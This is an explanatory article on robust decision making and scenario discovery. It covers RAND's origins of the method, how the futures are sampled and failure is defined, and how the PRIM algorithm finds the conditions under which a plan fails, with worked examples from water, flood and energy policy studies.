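# Scenario discovery and vulnerability analysis in robust decision making

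## What robust decision making is and when to use it

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for choosing a plan when people do not know, or cannot agree, how likely different futures are. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute in California, began developing it in the 1990s. Analysts run a computer model of a plan over hundreds to millions of possible futures, look for the conditions under which the plan fails, and then try to fix it. A set of conditions that makes failure likely is called a vulnerability, and using an algorithm to find such sets is called scenario discovery. RDM is one of a family of methods known as decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), and has been applied to water supply, flood risk, energy and defence. Robert Lempert, one of its main developers, writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that RDM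 aims to manage uncertainty through the choice of action, without relying on science to reduce all the uncertainties that matter.

### Basic terms

An example from Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book about an older RAND method, introduces the vocabulary. Someone is planning a Friday dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on dry weather, a car that has been unreliable, and a guest who likes seafood.

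The strategy is the plan under test, including any rules for changing it later, such as asking for an indoor table if Friday morning's forecast is for rain. A future is one complete set of values for the uncertain factors, such as the weather is dry, the car starts, and the guest likes seafood. Three factors with two values each make eight futures.

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely different futures are. For someone planning a first date, the other person's taste in food is deeply uncertain, because two of the planner's friends might give very different odds and neither could show the other to be wrong. Friday's rain is not deeply uncertain once a good forecast exists, because most people will accept the forecaster's probability.

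Exploratory modelling means running a model to see what follows from many different assumptions, rather than to predict. Here the model is simple counting. The current plan succeeds in one of the eight futures. If the restaurant will move the couple indoors when it rains, the plan succeeds in two. If the planner also asks about food when inviting the guest, and changes restaurant if necessary, it succeeds in four. With a neighbour's promise to lend a car as well, it succeeds in all eight. These counts are not probabilities. Success in one future of eight does not mean a 12.5 per cent chance of a good evening, because nobody has claimed that the eight futures are equally likely. Likewise, when a plan in a real study fails in 120 of 200 futures, that does not mean it has a 60 per cent risk of failure.

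### Predict then act, or test then repair

The usual way to analyse a decision is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The parties agree on a probability for each future and score each option in each future. For each option, they then multiply each score by the probability of that future and add up the results to get its expected utility.

Suppose the seafood restaurant is worth 10 if the guest likes seafood and 0 if not, while a plain bistro is worth 7 either way. If the chance that the guest dislikes seafood is q, the seafood restaurant has an expected value of 10 × (1 − q), which is higher than 7 only when q is below 0.3. One friend puts q at 0.1 and recommends the seafood restaurant, by 9 to 7. The other puts it at 0.6 and recommends the bistro, by 7 to 4. They can't use the calculation to agree on a restaurant because they disagree about q.

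RDM uses the same information in the opposite order. The analyst starts with a plan, finds where it fails, and then works out what someone would have to believe to prefer it anyway. Here, they would have to believe that the chance of dislike is under 30 per cent. The friends can agree on that figure while still disagreeing about q, and it shows them the one thing worth finding out before Friday. This is a break-even calculation, which RDM extends to many uncertain factors at once by using a simulation model to do the scoring.

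*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls predicting the future and then choosing a plan "predict-then-act", and describes RDM as running that analysis backward. It warns that when predictions are poor, parties who predict first may argue about projections and never get to the plan, or may settle on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

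Their example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, a federal guarantee to American insurers against losses from very large attacks, which came up for renewal in 2007. Whether it would save or cost taxpayers money depended partly on how generously a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed no compensation, which few people found realistic, and estimated that the act would be costly. RAND's analysts let compensation range from 0 to 100 per cent and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. The two inputs that best separated the good cases from the bad were the compensation rate and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. At almost any other compensation rate, the act was expected to save taxpayers money, so the official estimate depended on the agencies' assumption of no compensation.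 Congress renewed the act, and Lempert and colleagues, who were assessing RAND's own work, say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

### Origins at RAND

RDM grew out of a dispute over combat models. In the early 1980s RAND invested heavily in computer simulations of military campaigns to advise on weapons purchases and strategy, but some of its staff distrusted the simulations. One weakness of such models, according to Davis in *Exploratory Analysis*, was that modellers too often suppressed uncertainty, for instance by replacing random effects with their average.

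The quarrel between sceptics and modellers at RAND came to a head during the Falklands war. Argentine forces landed on the islands in April 1982, a British task force sailed for the South Atlantic, and everyone knew which forces each side had. The sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the fighting before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models were for "insight", and the sceptics wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the modellers had two months to make the prediction, but in an interview, Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*, he says they had one. He joined RAND only in the mid-1980s, so he presumably heard the story from colleagues. He thinks the sceptics should instead have asked whether the models could help the British decide what forces to bring and how to use them.

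Steven Bankes, also at RAND, worked out what "insight" could mean. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) tells a fictional story in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff commission a combat simulation that includes everything. It has several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, and its operators have time to run only a few cases. Its owners eventually abandon it and start work on a successor. Bankes did not think size was the problem, since very large simulations of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions had succeeded. Those simulations worked because engineers could check their predictions against experiments, which is impossible for a model of a third world war.

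A year later, in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes distinguished two uses of models. A consolidative model combines what is known into one package that, once validated, can stand in for the real system. Analysts use an exploratory model to trace the consequences of many sets of assumptions without favouring any of them. Each run is therefore an experiment on the assumptions, and its result takes the form "if this, then that". Bankes had already argued that a study should deliver a chain of reasoning that people can inspect for themselves, with model runs supplying some of the links.

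A second strand came from the US Army, which wanted to plan its doctrine as much as thirty years ahead and had been extrapolating trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from the existing plan. Planners list its assumptions and pick out those that are both essential to the plan ("load-bearing", in Dewar's later book) and vulnerable, meaning that they could fail within the planning period. For each of these, planners define signposts (events that show the assumption is failing), shaping actions to keep it from failing, and hedging actions in case it fails anyway. If a dinner is planned for the patio, the weather forecast is a signpost. If a trip depends on a car that might break down, taking it to the garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

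When a failed assumption surprises planners, it is often one they never wrote down. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans, late in 2000, assumed that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised to hear this called an assumption, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Assumption-Based Planning relies on people to find such assumptions by reading documents and interviewing staff. RDM also looks for the assumptions a plan depends on, but uses a computer for part of the search. This helps most when no single failed assumption would make the plan fail but several together would.

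Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes combined these strands in their 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They asked analysts to consider many diverse futures, seek robust strategies rather than optimal ones, make those strategies adaptive (able to change as information arrives), and use computers to help people deliberate. RAND published its first studies of this kind in 1996, but its researchers adopted the name robust decision making around the time of the book.

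### The five steps

Lempert describes the process in five steps. The 2013 account had four, with an arrow from the analysis of failures back to the start in place of the fifth. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, provides an example. Its 2005 plan aimed to meet growing demand by raising groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent, and it did not consider climate change. RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan in 2007.

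The work begins with framing, in which the parties to the decision state their goals, the actions open to them, the factors they are unsure about, and the model that connects actions to results. The water agency's study had six uncertain factors, including the future climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's own ability to carry out its plan. The agency also defined failure as any case in which the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate behind the original plan.

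Next, analysts run the model for every combination of strategy and future and store the results in a database. When RAND ran the 2005 plan through 200 futures, the plan failed in 120.

In the third step, vulnerability analysis, analysts look for what the failures have in common. They usually use an algorithm such as the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which searches for a simply described region of futures where failures are dense. For the water agency, three of the six factors mattered, and only in combination: a fall in precipitation of 10 per cent or more, a fall of 3 per cent or more in the share of precipitation that seeps into the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. If all three happened, costs would be high; otherwise the plan should do reasonably well. Managers can discuss this finding without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

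The fourth step, trade-off analysis, compares strategies. An early RDM study of climate policy, which Lempert describes, compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus technology subsidies over 1,611 futures. The analysts charted which strategy did better for each combination of two probabilities, the probability that climate damage would be high and the probability that market failures would slow the spread of clean technology. The tax alone did better where both probabilities were low, and the combination did better over most of the chart. Readers could use the chart to see which policy their own beliefs supported. To call either strategy robust, analysts must also choose a measure of robustness, and different measures can rank the same strategies differently.

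In the fifth step, analysts use what they have learned to devise new strategies and new futures, then repeat the cycle. RAND tested a version of the water plan that kept the same near-term actions but added a check every five years on the gap between projected supply and demand, with corrective action if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures from 120 to about 30. Extra investment in recycling and in storing surplus water for dry years reduced them to 25, so most of the improvement came from the agency's readiness to revise its plan. New futures also matter because a conclusion may hold only for the ones the analysts examined. The carbon tax study based its conclusions on six of the model's thirty uncertain inputs. While the paper was being written, a search algorithm looked for counter-examples among the other inputs and found no plausible ones.

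### When ordinary decision analysis is the better tool

RDM's developers do not recommend it for every decision. Lempert and colleagues accept that predict-then-act methods work well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. For example, managers at a motor insurer with decades of claims data can agree on probabilities. Maximising expected value uses all of that information, while counting the futures in which a price fails would discard some of it. In an older strand of the work, Dewar and colleagues considered it reasonable to plan for the single most likely future when the world is stable, and Dewar expected his method to add little in those conditions.

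In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) modelled a town that wants to release pollution into a lake without tipping it into a possibly irreversible, algae-choked state, but nobody knows where the tipping point lies. They compared maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle, and three versions of robust decision making. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. People tend to forget the second condition. If there are only two options and nobody can alter either, finding out where one fails may help the planner choose between them, but the planner can't use that knowledge to improve either option.

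Lempert acknowledges that many decision makers cannot afford to build a suitable model for RDM. For a small or easily reversed decision, a list of the assumptions the plan depends on may be the only analysis worth paying for.

Where RDM does fit, its developers offer it as support for deliberation. The parties discuss their goals, the analysts run the model, and the parties then reconsider the options and sometimes the goals. They don't use a formula to make the final choice. The water agency's managers chose the plan that still failed in 25 futures, although a version with every proposed enhancement added removed almost all the failures RAND had found. That version was also harder to carry out, according to a rough ranking of difficulty that RAND used because it lacked better cost data.

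## Framing the decision and generating the futures

Analysts can find a failure in an RDM study only if the model can produce it and the set of futures includes the conditions that cause it. They choose the model and the futures in the framing step, before the main runs begin.

### The XLRM table

RAND's analysts organise the framing step with a four-part table called XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors outside the decision makers' control. L stands for policy levers, the actions that make up the strategies. R stands for relationships, usually a simulation model, and M stands for measures of performance.

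*Ensuring Robust Flood Risk Management in Ho Chi Minh City* (Lempert, Kalra and colleagues, 2013) fills in the table for one canal district of the city. A drainage system designed in 1999 was nearly complete there, but storms of more than 100 mm had become three times as frequent, a much larger increase than planners had predicted.

| Part | Entries for Ho Chi Minh City |
|---|---|
| X: uncertain factors | Rainfall intensity; height of the Saigon River; population; where people live; poverty rate; how badly a given depth of water affects people; three similar factors for the economy |
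| L: policy levers | The new drainage system, alone or with groundwater management, rainwater capture, raised homes, or relocation from the worst-flooded areas |
| R: relationships | A storm-water model; maps of people and buildings; a model that combines these into flood risk |
| M: measures | Poor people affected by floods each year; other people affected each year; share of economic output lost |

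A single run uses all four parts. The future sets the rainfall and river level, and the storm-water model uses these to calculate how deep the water gets in each area. The maps give the number of people living there, and a damage curve gives the share who suffer at that depth. Each lever changes one of these steps. Groundwater management, for instance, reduces how far the land sinks by up to 10 cm over thirty years.

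The table usually changes during a study. The analysts in Ho Chi Minh City worked with the city's flood control agency for about two months on the first version, then revised the model and the measures after a workshop. RAND's 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* prints late additions to its table in italics and argues that nobody can list every relevant factor in advance.

### Setting the ranges

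Each uncertain factor needs a lowest and a highest value. Analysts usually start from the spread of published estimates and widen it. Climate models suggested that heavy daily rain in South-East Asia could become up to 35 per cent more intense by the middle of the century. The flood model used three-hour storms, for which nobody had reliable projections, so the team tested increases in intensity of 0 to 60 per cent.

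Nobody had forecast the city's poverty rate either, so the team used conflicting estimates of the current rate. One estimate, based on the share of semi-permanent homes, was 2.4 per cent. Another, based on the share of housing that the government classed as slum or temporary, was 25 per cent. The population range was 7.4 million, roughly the current figure, to 19.1 million. Every projection showed the city growing, but the team included the low figure because it wanted some futures that resembled the present.

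The team set the upper limit for the river's rise at 100 cm because its storm-water model could not represent water flowing overland. The rise could reach 105 to 115 cm by 2045, with about 40 cm from sea-level rise, 45 cm from sinking land, and 20 to 30 cm from new dikes.

### Sampling the futures

The obvious way to choose futures is to build a grid by picking a few values for each factor and running every combination. With k factors at n values each, a grid has n^k futures. Three factors at ten values each make 1,000 futures, and six make a million. At one minute per run, testing one strategy in a million futures would take almost two years. Even at three values each, fifteen factors make more than 14 million futures.

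A smaller grid is too coarse. With six factors, 1,000 runs allow only three values per factor, such as rainfall increases of 0, 30 and 60 per cent. If a plan works at 0 and fails at 30, the analyst can't tell whether it starts to fail at 6 or at 25.

Latin hypercube sampling covers each factor's range finely without running every combination of values. Suppose a team can run only five futures and wants to vary three of the city's factors.

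1. Cut each factor's range into five slices of equal width. For rainfall, these are 0–12, 12–24, 24–36, 36–48 and 48–60 per cent.
2. Draw one value at random from each slice.
3. Shuffle each factor's five values separately.
4. Put the shuffled lists side by side and read across. Each row is a future.

The result might look like this, with the rows sorted by rainfall:

| Future | Rainfall increase | River rise | Population |
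|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 66 cm | 15.2 million |
| 2 | 15% | 93 cm | 8.6 million |
| 3 | 31% | 38 cm | 18.3 million |
| 4 | 40% | 81 cm | 11.0 million |
| 5 | 55% | 49 cm | 13.5 million |

Five runs sample each fifth of each range once, whereas a grid would need 125 runs. Lempert and colleagues generated 1,000 futures, using this method for five of the six factors behind the risk to people and a set of fixed levels for the river. Purely random draws would have left gaps. If an analyst cuts a range into 1,000 slices and draws 1,000 values at random, about 368 slices will be empty.

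Latin hypercube sampling doesn't guarantee good coverage of combinations of values. Among 1,000 futures, about ten will have two given factors in the top tenth of their ranges, but the chance that even one future has six given factors there is about one in a thousand. An analyst who fears a failure that occurs only when many factors are extreme at once has to search for it directly. Even spacing also doesn't mean that all values are equally likely, although *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) considers the objection that measuring robustness across futures introduces a hidden probability judgment.

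### Deciding what counts as failure

After the runs, analysts must mark the cases of interest, which are the runs where a strategy misses its goal. The simplest rule is a threshold on one result, such as the Californian water agency's limit of 20 per cent above expected cost. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) explains that analysts can also combine several thresholds or group runs with similar results.

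In Ho Chi Minh City, the threshold was the flood risk that people had faced before the new drainage system. A strategy succeeded in a future if it kept risk below that level for both the poor and the non-poor. The drainage system alone managed this in 36 of the 1,000 futures. In about 210 others, risk fell for the non-poor but rose for the poor. If the threshold had applied only to the non-poor, about a quarter of the futures would have counted as successes. Because successes were so rare, the team used its algorithm to find the conditions shared by the successes rather than those shared by the failures.

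That threshold is absolute, in that it does not depend on how other strategies perform. The alternative is a threshold on regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done there:

regret of a strategy in a future = best performance of any strategy in that future − performance of this strategy in that future

The two kinds of threshold can select different runs. Here are two invented flood plans, with damage in millions of dollars. Since less damage is better, a plan's regret is its damage minus the lowest damage in the same row.

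| Future | Damage, plan A | Damage, plan B | Regret, plan A | Regret, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Wet | 90 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Extreme | 200 | 190 | 10 | 0 |

If failure means damage above 100, both plans fail only in the extreme future, so this definition doesn't help in choosing between them. If failure means regret above 15, A fails in the wet future and B in the mild one. Neither fails in the extreme future, because neither plan would have done much better than the other. Lowering the damage limit to 80 makes A fail in the wet future as well, and lowering the regret limit to 5 makes A fail in the extreme one. Regret also depends on which plans are on the list. Adding a plan C that limits damage in the extreme future to 120 would raise A's regret there from 10 to 80, although A's damage would stay the same.

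Lempert and colleagues decided against using regret to measure performance in their Ho Chi Minh City study. They lacked cost data, and people disagreed about how hard each strategy would be to carry out, so it was difficult to say which strategy was best in a given future. The flood control agency also preferred a comparison with the risk the city already knew.

Whichever threshold they use, analysts should repeat the analysis with somewhat higher and lower values. If the conditions that separate failures from successes change completely, the finding depends more on the threshold than on the plan.

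### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

The early climate study described above used regret. *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) investigated when governments should subsidise low-emission energy technology as well as taxing carbon. According to standard economic theory, the tax is the most efficient policy unless there is a market failure. The possible failure here was that early buyers of a new technology help later ones without being paid for it. Their purchases lower its cost, and their experience shows others how well it works.

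The study used an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision makers and adds up the results. Each agent produces goods and chooses among three kinds of energy technology. High-emission technologies, like coal, start at $9 per gigajoule, medium-emission ones, like natural gas, at $8, and low-emission ones, like renewables or new nuclear plants, at $19. Agents weigh expected cost against expected performance and penalize uncertainty, more heavily if they are more risk-averse. They learn about performance from their own experience and from a random sample of other agents.

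The cost of a technology falls as more agents adopt it:

cost = first-unit cost × N^(−β)

N is the number of units that agents have adopted so far, and β sets how quickly the cost falls. If β is 0.2, each doubling of N cuts the cost by about 13 per cent, so the cost of the low-emission technology falls from $19 to $9 after between five and six doublings. Energy costs and climate damage both slow economic growth in the model.

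The model has more than 40 parameters. Robalino and Lempert took many of their ranges from published work, then rejected combinations that produced implausible results. The model had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995, and no technology could go from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than 20 years. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which creates new combinations from the more successful earlier ones, and found 1,611 that met these conditions. Carbon emissions in these futures ranged from 1 billion to more than 30 billion tonnes a year over the 21st century.

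They compared three adaptive strategies. The first was a tax that started at $100 per ton of carbon and grew by 5 per cent a year, but dropped back to $100 if the world economy stopped growing. The second was a subsidy that paid 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended permanently once the technology passed 50 per cent of the market, or if the technology had not reached 20 per cent after 15 years. The third combined the two.

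Robalino and Lempert reduced the number of factors to make the results readable. They fitted a regression to the 1,611 combinations to estimate how each parameter affected the chance that low-emission technology would have more than 20 per cent of the market in 2045. From the results, they chose four parameters: how fast the technology's cost falls, how many other agents each agent learns from, how risk-averse agents are, and how much their preferences differ. They added the severity of climate damage as a fifth, then compared the strategies over a grid of values for these five, with all other parameters at their averages.

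Regret was the difference in the present value of GDP from 1995 to 2045 between a strategy and the best strategy in the same future. The tax alone did best when agents were alike, learned little from one another, and brought costs down only slightly by adopting the technology. When these effects were larger, the combined policy did best. The subsidy alone was never a viable response.

Variety among the agents mattered because it meant some were already inclined to buy early, and the subsidy could lead them to do so. At moderate values for the other factors, both low and high risk aversion favoured the combined policy, while intermediate levels favoured the tax. Agents who don't mind risk will adopt the technology anyway, so the subsidy speeds up their adoption at little cost. Among very cautious agents, a few bad early experiences can delay adoption for a long time, and the subsidy can get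 it started.

Modest cost reductions were enough to justify the subsidy if agents varied and disliked risk. The required β was about 0.1, one sixth of the estimate for natural gas turbines. Robalino and Lempert concluded that a policy maker should prefer the combined policy at odds of about 1 to 2 (a one in three chance) that the wider benefits of early adoption are important. This figure depends on how they grouped the futures. They used six settings, from no such benefits to large ones, treated only the lowest as a world without them, and weighted the other five equally. Someone who expects tiny benefits would need different weights.

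### Errors in the futures and how to notice them

If a range is too narrow, a strategy can look safer than it is. In Ho Chi Minh City, the strategy that used every option at once kept risk down until rainfall intensity had risen by 32 per cent. If the team had stopped at 30 per cent, it would have found no rainfall limit. It found no limit for the river because this strategy coped with every level up to 100 cm, where the range ended. But the team's own estimates for sea level, sinking land and dikes add up to more than that. When a strategy still succeeds at the edge of a range, the analyst should extend the range or, if the model can't go further, say that the strategy's limit may lie beyond the range tested.

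Leaving out a factor is harder to notice. Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 points across all the parameters for counter-examples. Some of the cases in which the tax alone did better fitted their conclusion, because agents learned little or nothing. But the tax alone also did better in cases where energy costs had no effect on economic growth, and that effect was not among the five factors. They had chosen four of the five for their influence on market share, and a factor can affect which policy is better without affecting market share much. Lempert later reported that the search found no plausible counter-examples, although the study's own range for this effect started at zero.

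Such a search can't find a factor that nobody put in the model. Analysts need people to suggest missing factors, preferably including some people who dislike the plan. RAND's 2003 book recommends asking participants to suggest surprises that could make a strategy that looks robust fail, and then adding those surprises to the model.

Latin hypercube sampling shuffles each factor separately, which causes problems when factors move together. A larger population in Ho Chi Minh City would probably pump more groundwater, making the land sink and the river rise relative to it. But the sampling is as likely to pair a huge population with a small rise in the river as with a large one. The failures may then include very unlikely futures, while more likely combinations get too few runs.

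Robalino and Lempert checked their futures against history and removed some impossible pairs, including very fast learning with very steep cost reductions. However, the scale they later used to summarise their results raises both factors together, so its upper end seems to bring back the kind of future they had excluded. Analysts can catch this by plotting the sampled factors two at a time and asking a specialist whether the combinations in the corners make sense. If a combination is impossible, they can discard those futures, or sample the common cause and calculate both factors from it.

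A model can have well-chosen parameters and still use the wrong equations. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that people may be confident about a model's inputs but unsure how the system works. In an earlier version of the carbon tax model, climate damage depended on current emissions rather than on the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere, and the results were less favourable to the combined policy. More runs of the later model would not have shown this, because every run used the same damage equation.

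Analysts can test for this by treating the choice of equation as another uncertain factor and running each future through both versions. If a second version is impractical to build, they can at least list what the first one lacks. Robalino and Lempert's agents consult one another at random, whereas real firms have networks. The researchers thought their model of learning was almost certainly poor. They could compare their cost reductions with data on gas turbines, but had no real-world data on learning rates.

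## Finding the conditions of failure with PRIM

Once every run is labelled, the analyst has a large table with one row for each future, ending in 1 if the strategy failed and 0 if it didn't. The next step is to find a short description of the rows that end in 1. With two factors, this is as easy as plotting the runs, colouring the failures and drawing a rectangle around them. Nine factors would require 36 such plots, one for each pair, and a failure that takes three conditions at once may not stand out on any of them.

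Friedman and Fisher (1999) introduced the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* as a general way to find regions of a database where some quantity is unusually large, and tried it on scientific and commercial data. In scenario discovery, the quantity is the 0-or-1 label, so its average over any group of runs is the share that failed. Bryant and Lempert (2010) demonstrated this use in *Thinking Inside the Box*. PRIM is still the predominant algorithm for scenario discovery, according to ter Horst and colleagues.

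### The search step by step

PRIM produces a box, a short list of limits such as "rainfall up by more than 30 per cent and the river up by more than 50 cm". It starts with a box that contains all the runs and then trims it.

1. Label each run 1 for a failure or 0 for a success.
2. Start with a box that contains every run.
3. For each factor, test two cuts, one removing the runs with the lowest values and one removing the runs with the highest. Each cut takes a fixed fraction of the runs still in the box. This fraction, alpha, is usually between 5 and 10 per cent.
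4. Make the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and ignore the others.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the smaller box until it reaches a minimum size, keeping a record of every box along the way.
6. Put thin slices back wherever this does not lower the share of failures.
7. Choose a box, remove its runs from the data, and search the remaining runs for another.

Analysts call the trimming "peeling", the record of boxes the "peeling trajectory", and step 6 "pasting". With nine numerical factors, PRIM compares 18 possible cuts at each peel.

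The method is "patient" because each cut is small. Friedman and Fisher contrast it with greedy methods, which take large steps and use up the data quickly. Three halvings would reduce 882 runs to 110, so a single bad choice could ruin the search. Removing 10 per cent at a time takes about 20 cuts to reach that number, so a mistake in one of them matters much less.

Small cuts have a disadvantage too, because each choice depends on the few runs in the slice. In *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) give the number of runs in the next slice after j cuts:

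runs in slice = α × (1 − α)^j × N

With a total of N = 882 runs and an alpha of 0.1, the first slice holds 88 runs and the twentieth about 12. If half of all possible futures in a slice are failures, an estimate of that share from 88 runs will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 12 runs by about 14. PRIM may therefore cut the wrong factor late in the search. Arzamasov and Böhm found that when the whole data set is small, the resulting boxes are largely random.

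Pasting can undo a cut that later cuts have made unnecessary. Early in a search, PRIM may cut runs with a low river because they rarely fail, since most have too little rain to flood anything. Once PRIM has also cut the runs with light rain, low-river runs with heavier rain may fail as often as the others, and pasting can put them back. The step seems to matter little in practice. Arzamasov and Böhm left it out of their main experiments and found that this did not significantly change the results.

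### One cut by hand

Suppose an analyst tests a flood plan in 20 runs with two uncertain factors, rainfall and river level. The plan fails in 5 runs, a share of 0.25. With an alpha of 0.1, each cut removes two runs, and the analyst has four cuts to compare.

| Runs removed | Failures removed | Failures left | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the least rain | 0 | 5 of 18 | 0.278 |
| Two with the most rain | 1 | 4 of 18 | 0.222 |
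| Two with the lowest river | 1 | 4 of 18 | 0.222 |
| Two with the highest river | 1 | 4 of 18 | 0.222 |

PRIM removes the two runs with the least rain. The box now has a lower limit on rainfall, between the second-driest and third-driest runs. PRIM then tests four new cuts on the remaining 18 runs.

This rule can go wrong when a factor is a category, because PRIM must remove a whole category at once. Suppose the pumps work in 10 of the 20 runs and are broken in the other 10, which include 3 of the 5 failures. Removing every run with working pumps leaves 3 failures in 10 runs, a share of 0.30. This is higher than 0.278, so PRIM would make this cut, even though it discards half the runs and two of the failures.

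Friedman and Fisher suggested dividing the gain by the number of runs removed:

score of a cut = (share of failures after − share before) ÷ runs removed

The pump cut now scores 0.05 ÷ 10, or 0.005, and the rainfall cut scores 0.028 ÷ 2, or 0.014, so PRIM makes the rainfall cut. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) compares the two rules on three sets of model runs. In a study of European energy policy with 46 factors, some of them categorical, the second rule found boxes that held more of the failures and fewer successes. When every factor was continuous, the rules gave almost identical results. Analysts should use the second rule if any of their factors are categorical.

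### Coverage, density and interpretability

Three measures describe how good a box is. Two of them are simple ratios:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all runs in the box

In the flood example, the starting box has a coverage of 1 and a density of 0.25. The first cut removes no failures, so it raises density to 0.278 and leaves coverage at 1. Eventually PRIM runs out of cuts that remove no failures. Suppose it has narrowed the box to nine runs that include all five failures, with a density of 0.56. Trimming the box to four runs, all failures, would raise density to 1 but lower coverage to 0.8.

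The documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a transport-planning toolkit that includes PRIM, compares the trade-off between coverage and density to the one between false negatives and false positives. High coverage means few false negatives (failures outside the box), and high density means few false positives (successes inside it). Which matters more depends on how the box will be used. Planners who want to repair a strategy need coverage, because a repair designed for the conditions in the box may not prevent failures outside it. Density matters more if the city will start an expensive programme as soon as conditions enter the box.

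Density also means little without the overall failure rate. The Californian water agency's plan failed in 120 of 200 futures, so a box drawn at random would have a density of around 0.6. If only a tenth of the runs fail, a box with that density has six times the overall failure rate.

The third measure, interpretability, is how easily people can understand and use the result. It has no agreed formula. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, treats it as something that decreases as the number of boxes and the number of limited factors increase:

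interpretability = f(number of boxes, number of limited factors), where f falls as either number rises

In practice, analysts just count the regions and the uncertainties in each. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice from the scenario planner Peter Schwartz to use no more than three or four regions, each involving two or three uncertainties.

Improving one of the three measures usually worsens another. Extra limits tend to raise density but make the box harder to explain, while extra boxes capture more failures but give people more to remember. Bryant notes that no all-purpose formula exists for combining the measures. PRIM therefore produces a series of boxes, and the analyst picks one.

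### The renewable-energy data

Bryant and Lempert demonstrated the method on a proposal that the United States should get 25 per cent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. In a RAND report, Toman, Griffin and Lempert (2008) had studied how the proposal would affect consumers' energy bills and carbon emissions. Their model balances supply and demand in the electricity and motor fuel markets in 2025. It replaces some fossil energy with renewables, works out the new prices, and calculates how much less energy people buy. Biomass (plant matter for fuel) links the two markets, since both power stations and biofuel producers use it.

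The possible costs were large. In *Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions*, Lempert (2008) puts spending on motor fuel without the policy at $496 billion. Under the federal Energy Information Administration's assumptions, the policy would add $68 billion.

A run counted as a failure if the policy's economic cost was unacceptably high. Bryant and Lempert used Latin hypercube sampling to choose 882 futures over nine factors, and the policy failed in 89 of them, roughly the most expensive tenth.

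In *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, the developers of the Exploratory Modeling and Analysis (EMA) Workbench, a free Python package, reran the analysis with data that Bryant gave them. Their numbers differ slightly from the 2010 originals because the two programs score cuts and break ties differently. They set alpha to 0.1. The box they examined most closely, number 21 on the trajectory, limits four of the nine factors.

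| Factor | Range tested | Limit in box 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Response of fuel demand to price (elasticity) | −0.8 to −0.2 | Weaker than −0.42 |
| Price of biomass once the cheap supply runs out | $90 to $200 a ton | Above $150 |
| Supply of cheap biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons | Below 756 million |
| Biofuel production cost | $67 to $134 per unit | Above $73 |
| Biofuel yield | 80 to 100 gallons a ton | None |
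| Electricity produced alongside biofuel | 0 to 2 kWh a gallon | None |
| Distribution of biomass supply | 0 to 1 | None |
| Response of oil supply to price (elasticity) | 0.2 to 0.6 | None |
| Shift in the oil supply curve | −10 to +10% | None |

An elasticity of −0.42 means that when the price of fuel rises by 10 per cent, people buy about 4.2 per cent less of it.

### Choosing a box

The box holds 87 of the 882 runs, and 67 of those 87 are failures, so its density is 0.770. The share of failures across all runs is 0.101. The box contains 67 of the 89 failures, so its coverage is 0.753. The boxes at either end of the trajectory show what the analyst gives up by choosing this one.

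| Box | Limited factors | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 882 | 89 | 1.000 | 0.101 |
| Box 21 | 4 | 87 | 67 | 0.753 | 0.770 |
| Last box | 6 | 45 | 45 | 0.506 | 1.000 |

The last box contains only failures, but it misses 44 of the 89 and takes six conditions to describe. Box 21 captures 22 more failures with two fewer conditions, though it also includes 20 successes.

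Analysts using TMIP-EMAT can end up with the last box by accident, because its PRIM selects that box by default. In one of the toolkit's own examples, the last box has a density of 0.996 but a coverage of only 0.21. Its position also depends on the minimum box size. The current documentation for EMA Workbench's *prim* gives a default of 5 per cent of the runs, which is 45 runs here. The manual for *sdprim*, in Bryant's own R package sdtoolkit, gives a default of 0.1 per cent, so a search of the same data could continue down to a single run, where a density of 1 is worthless.

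### Checking the limits

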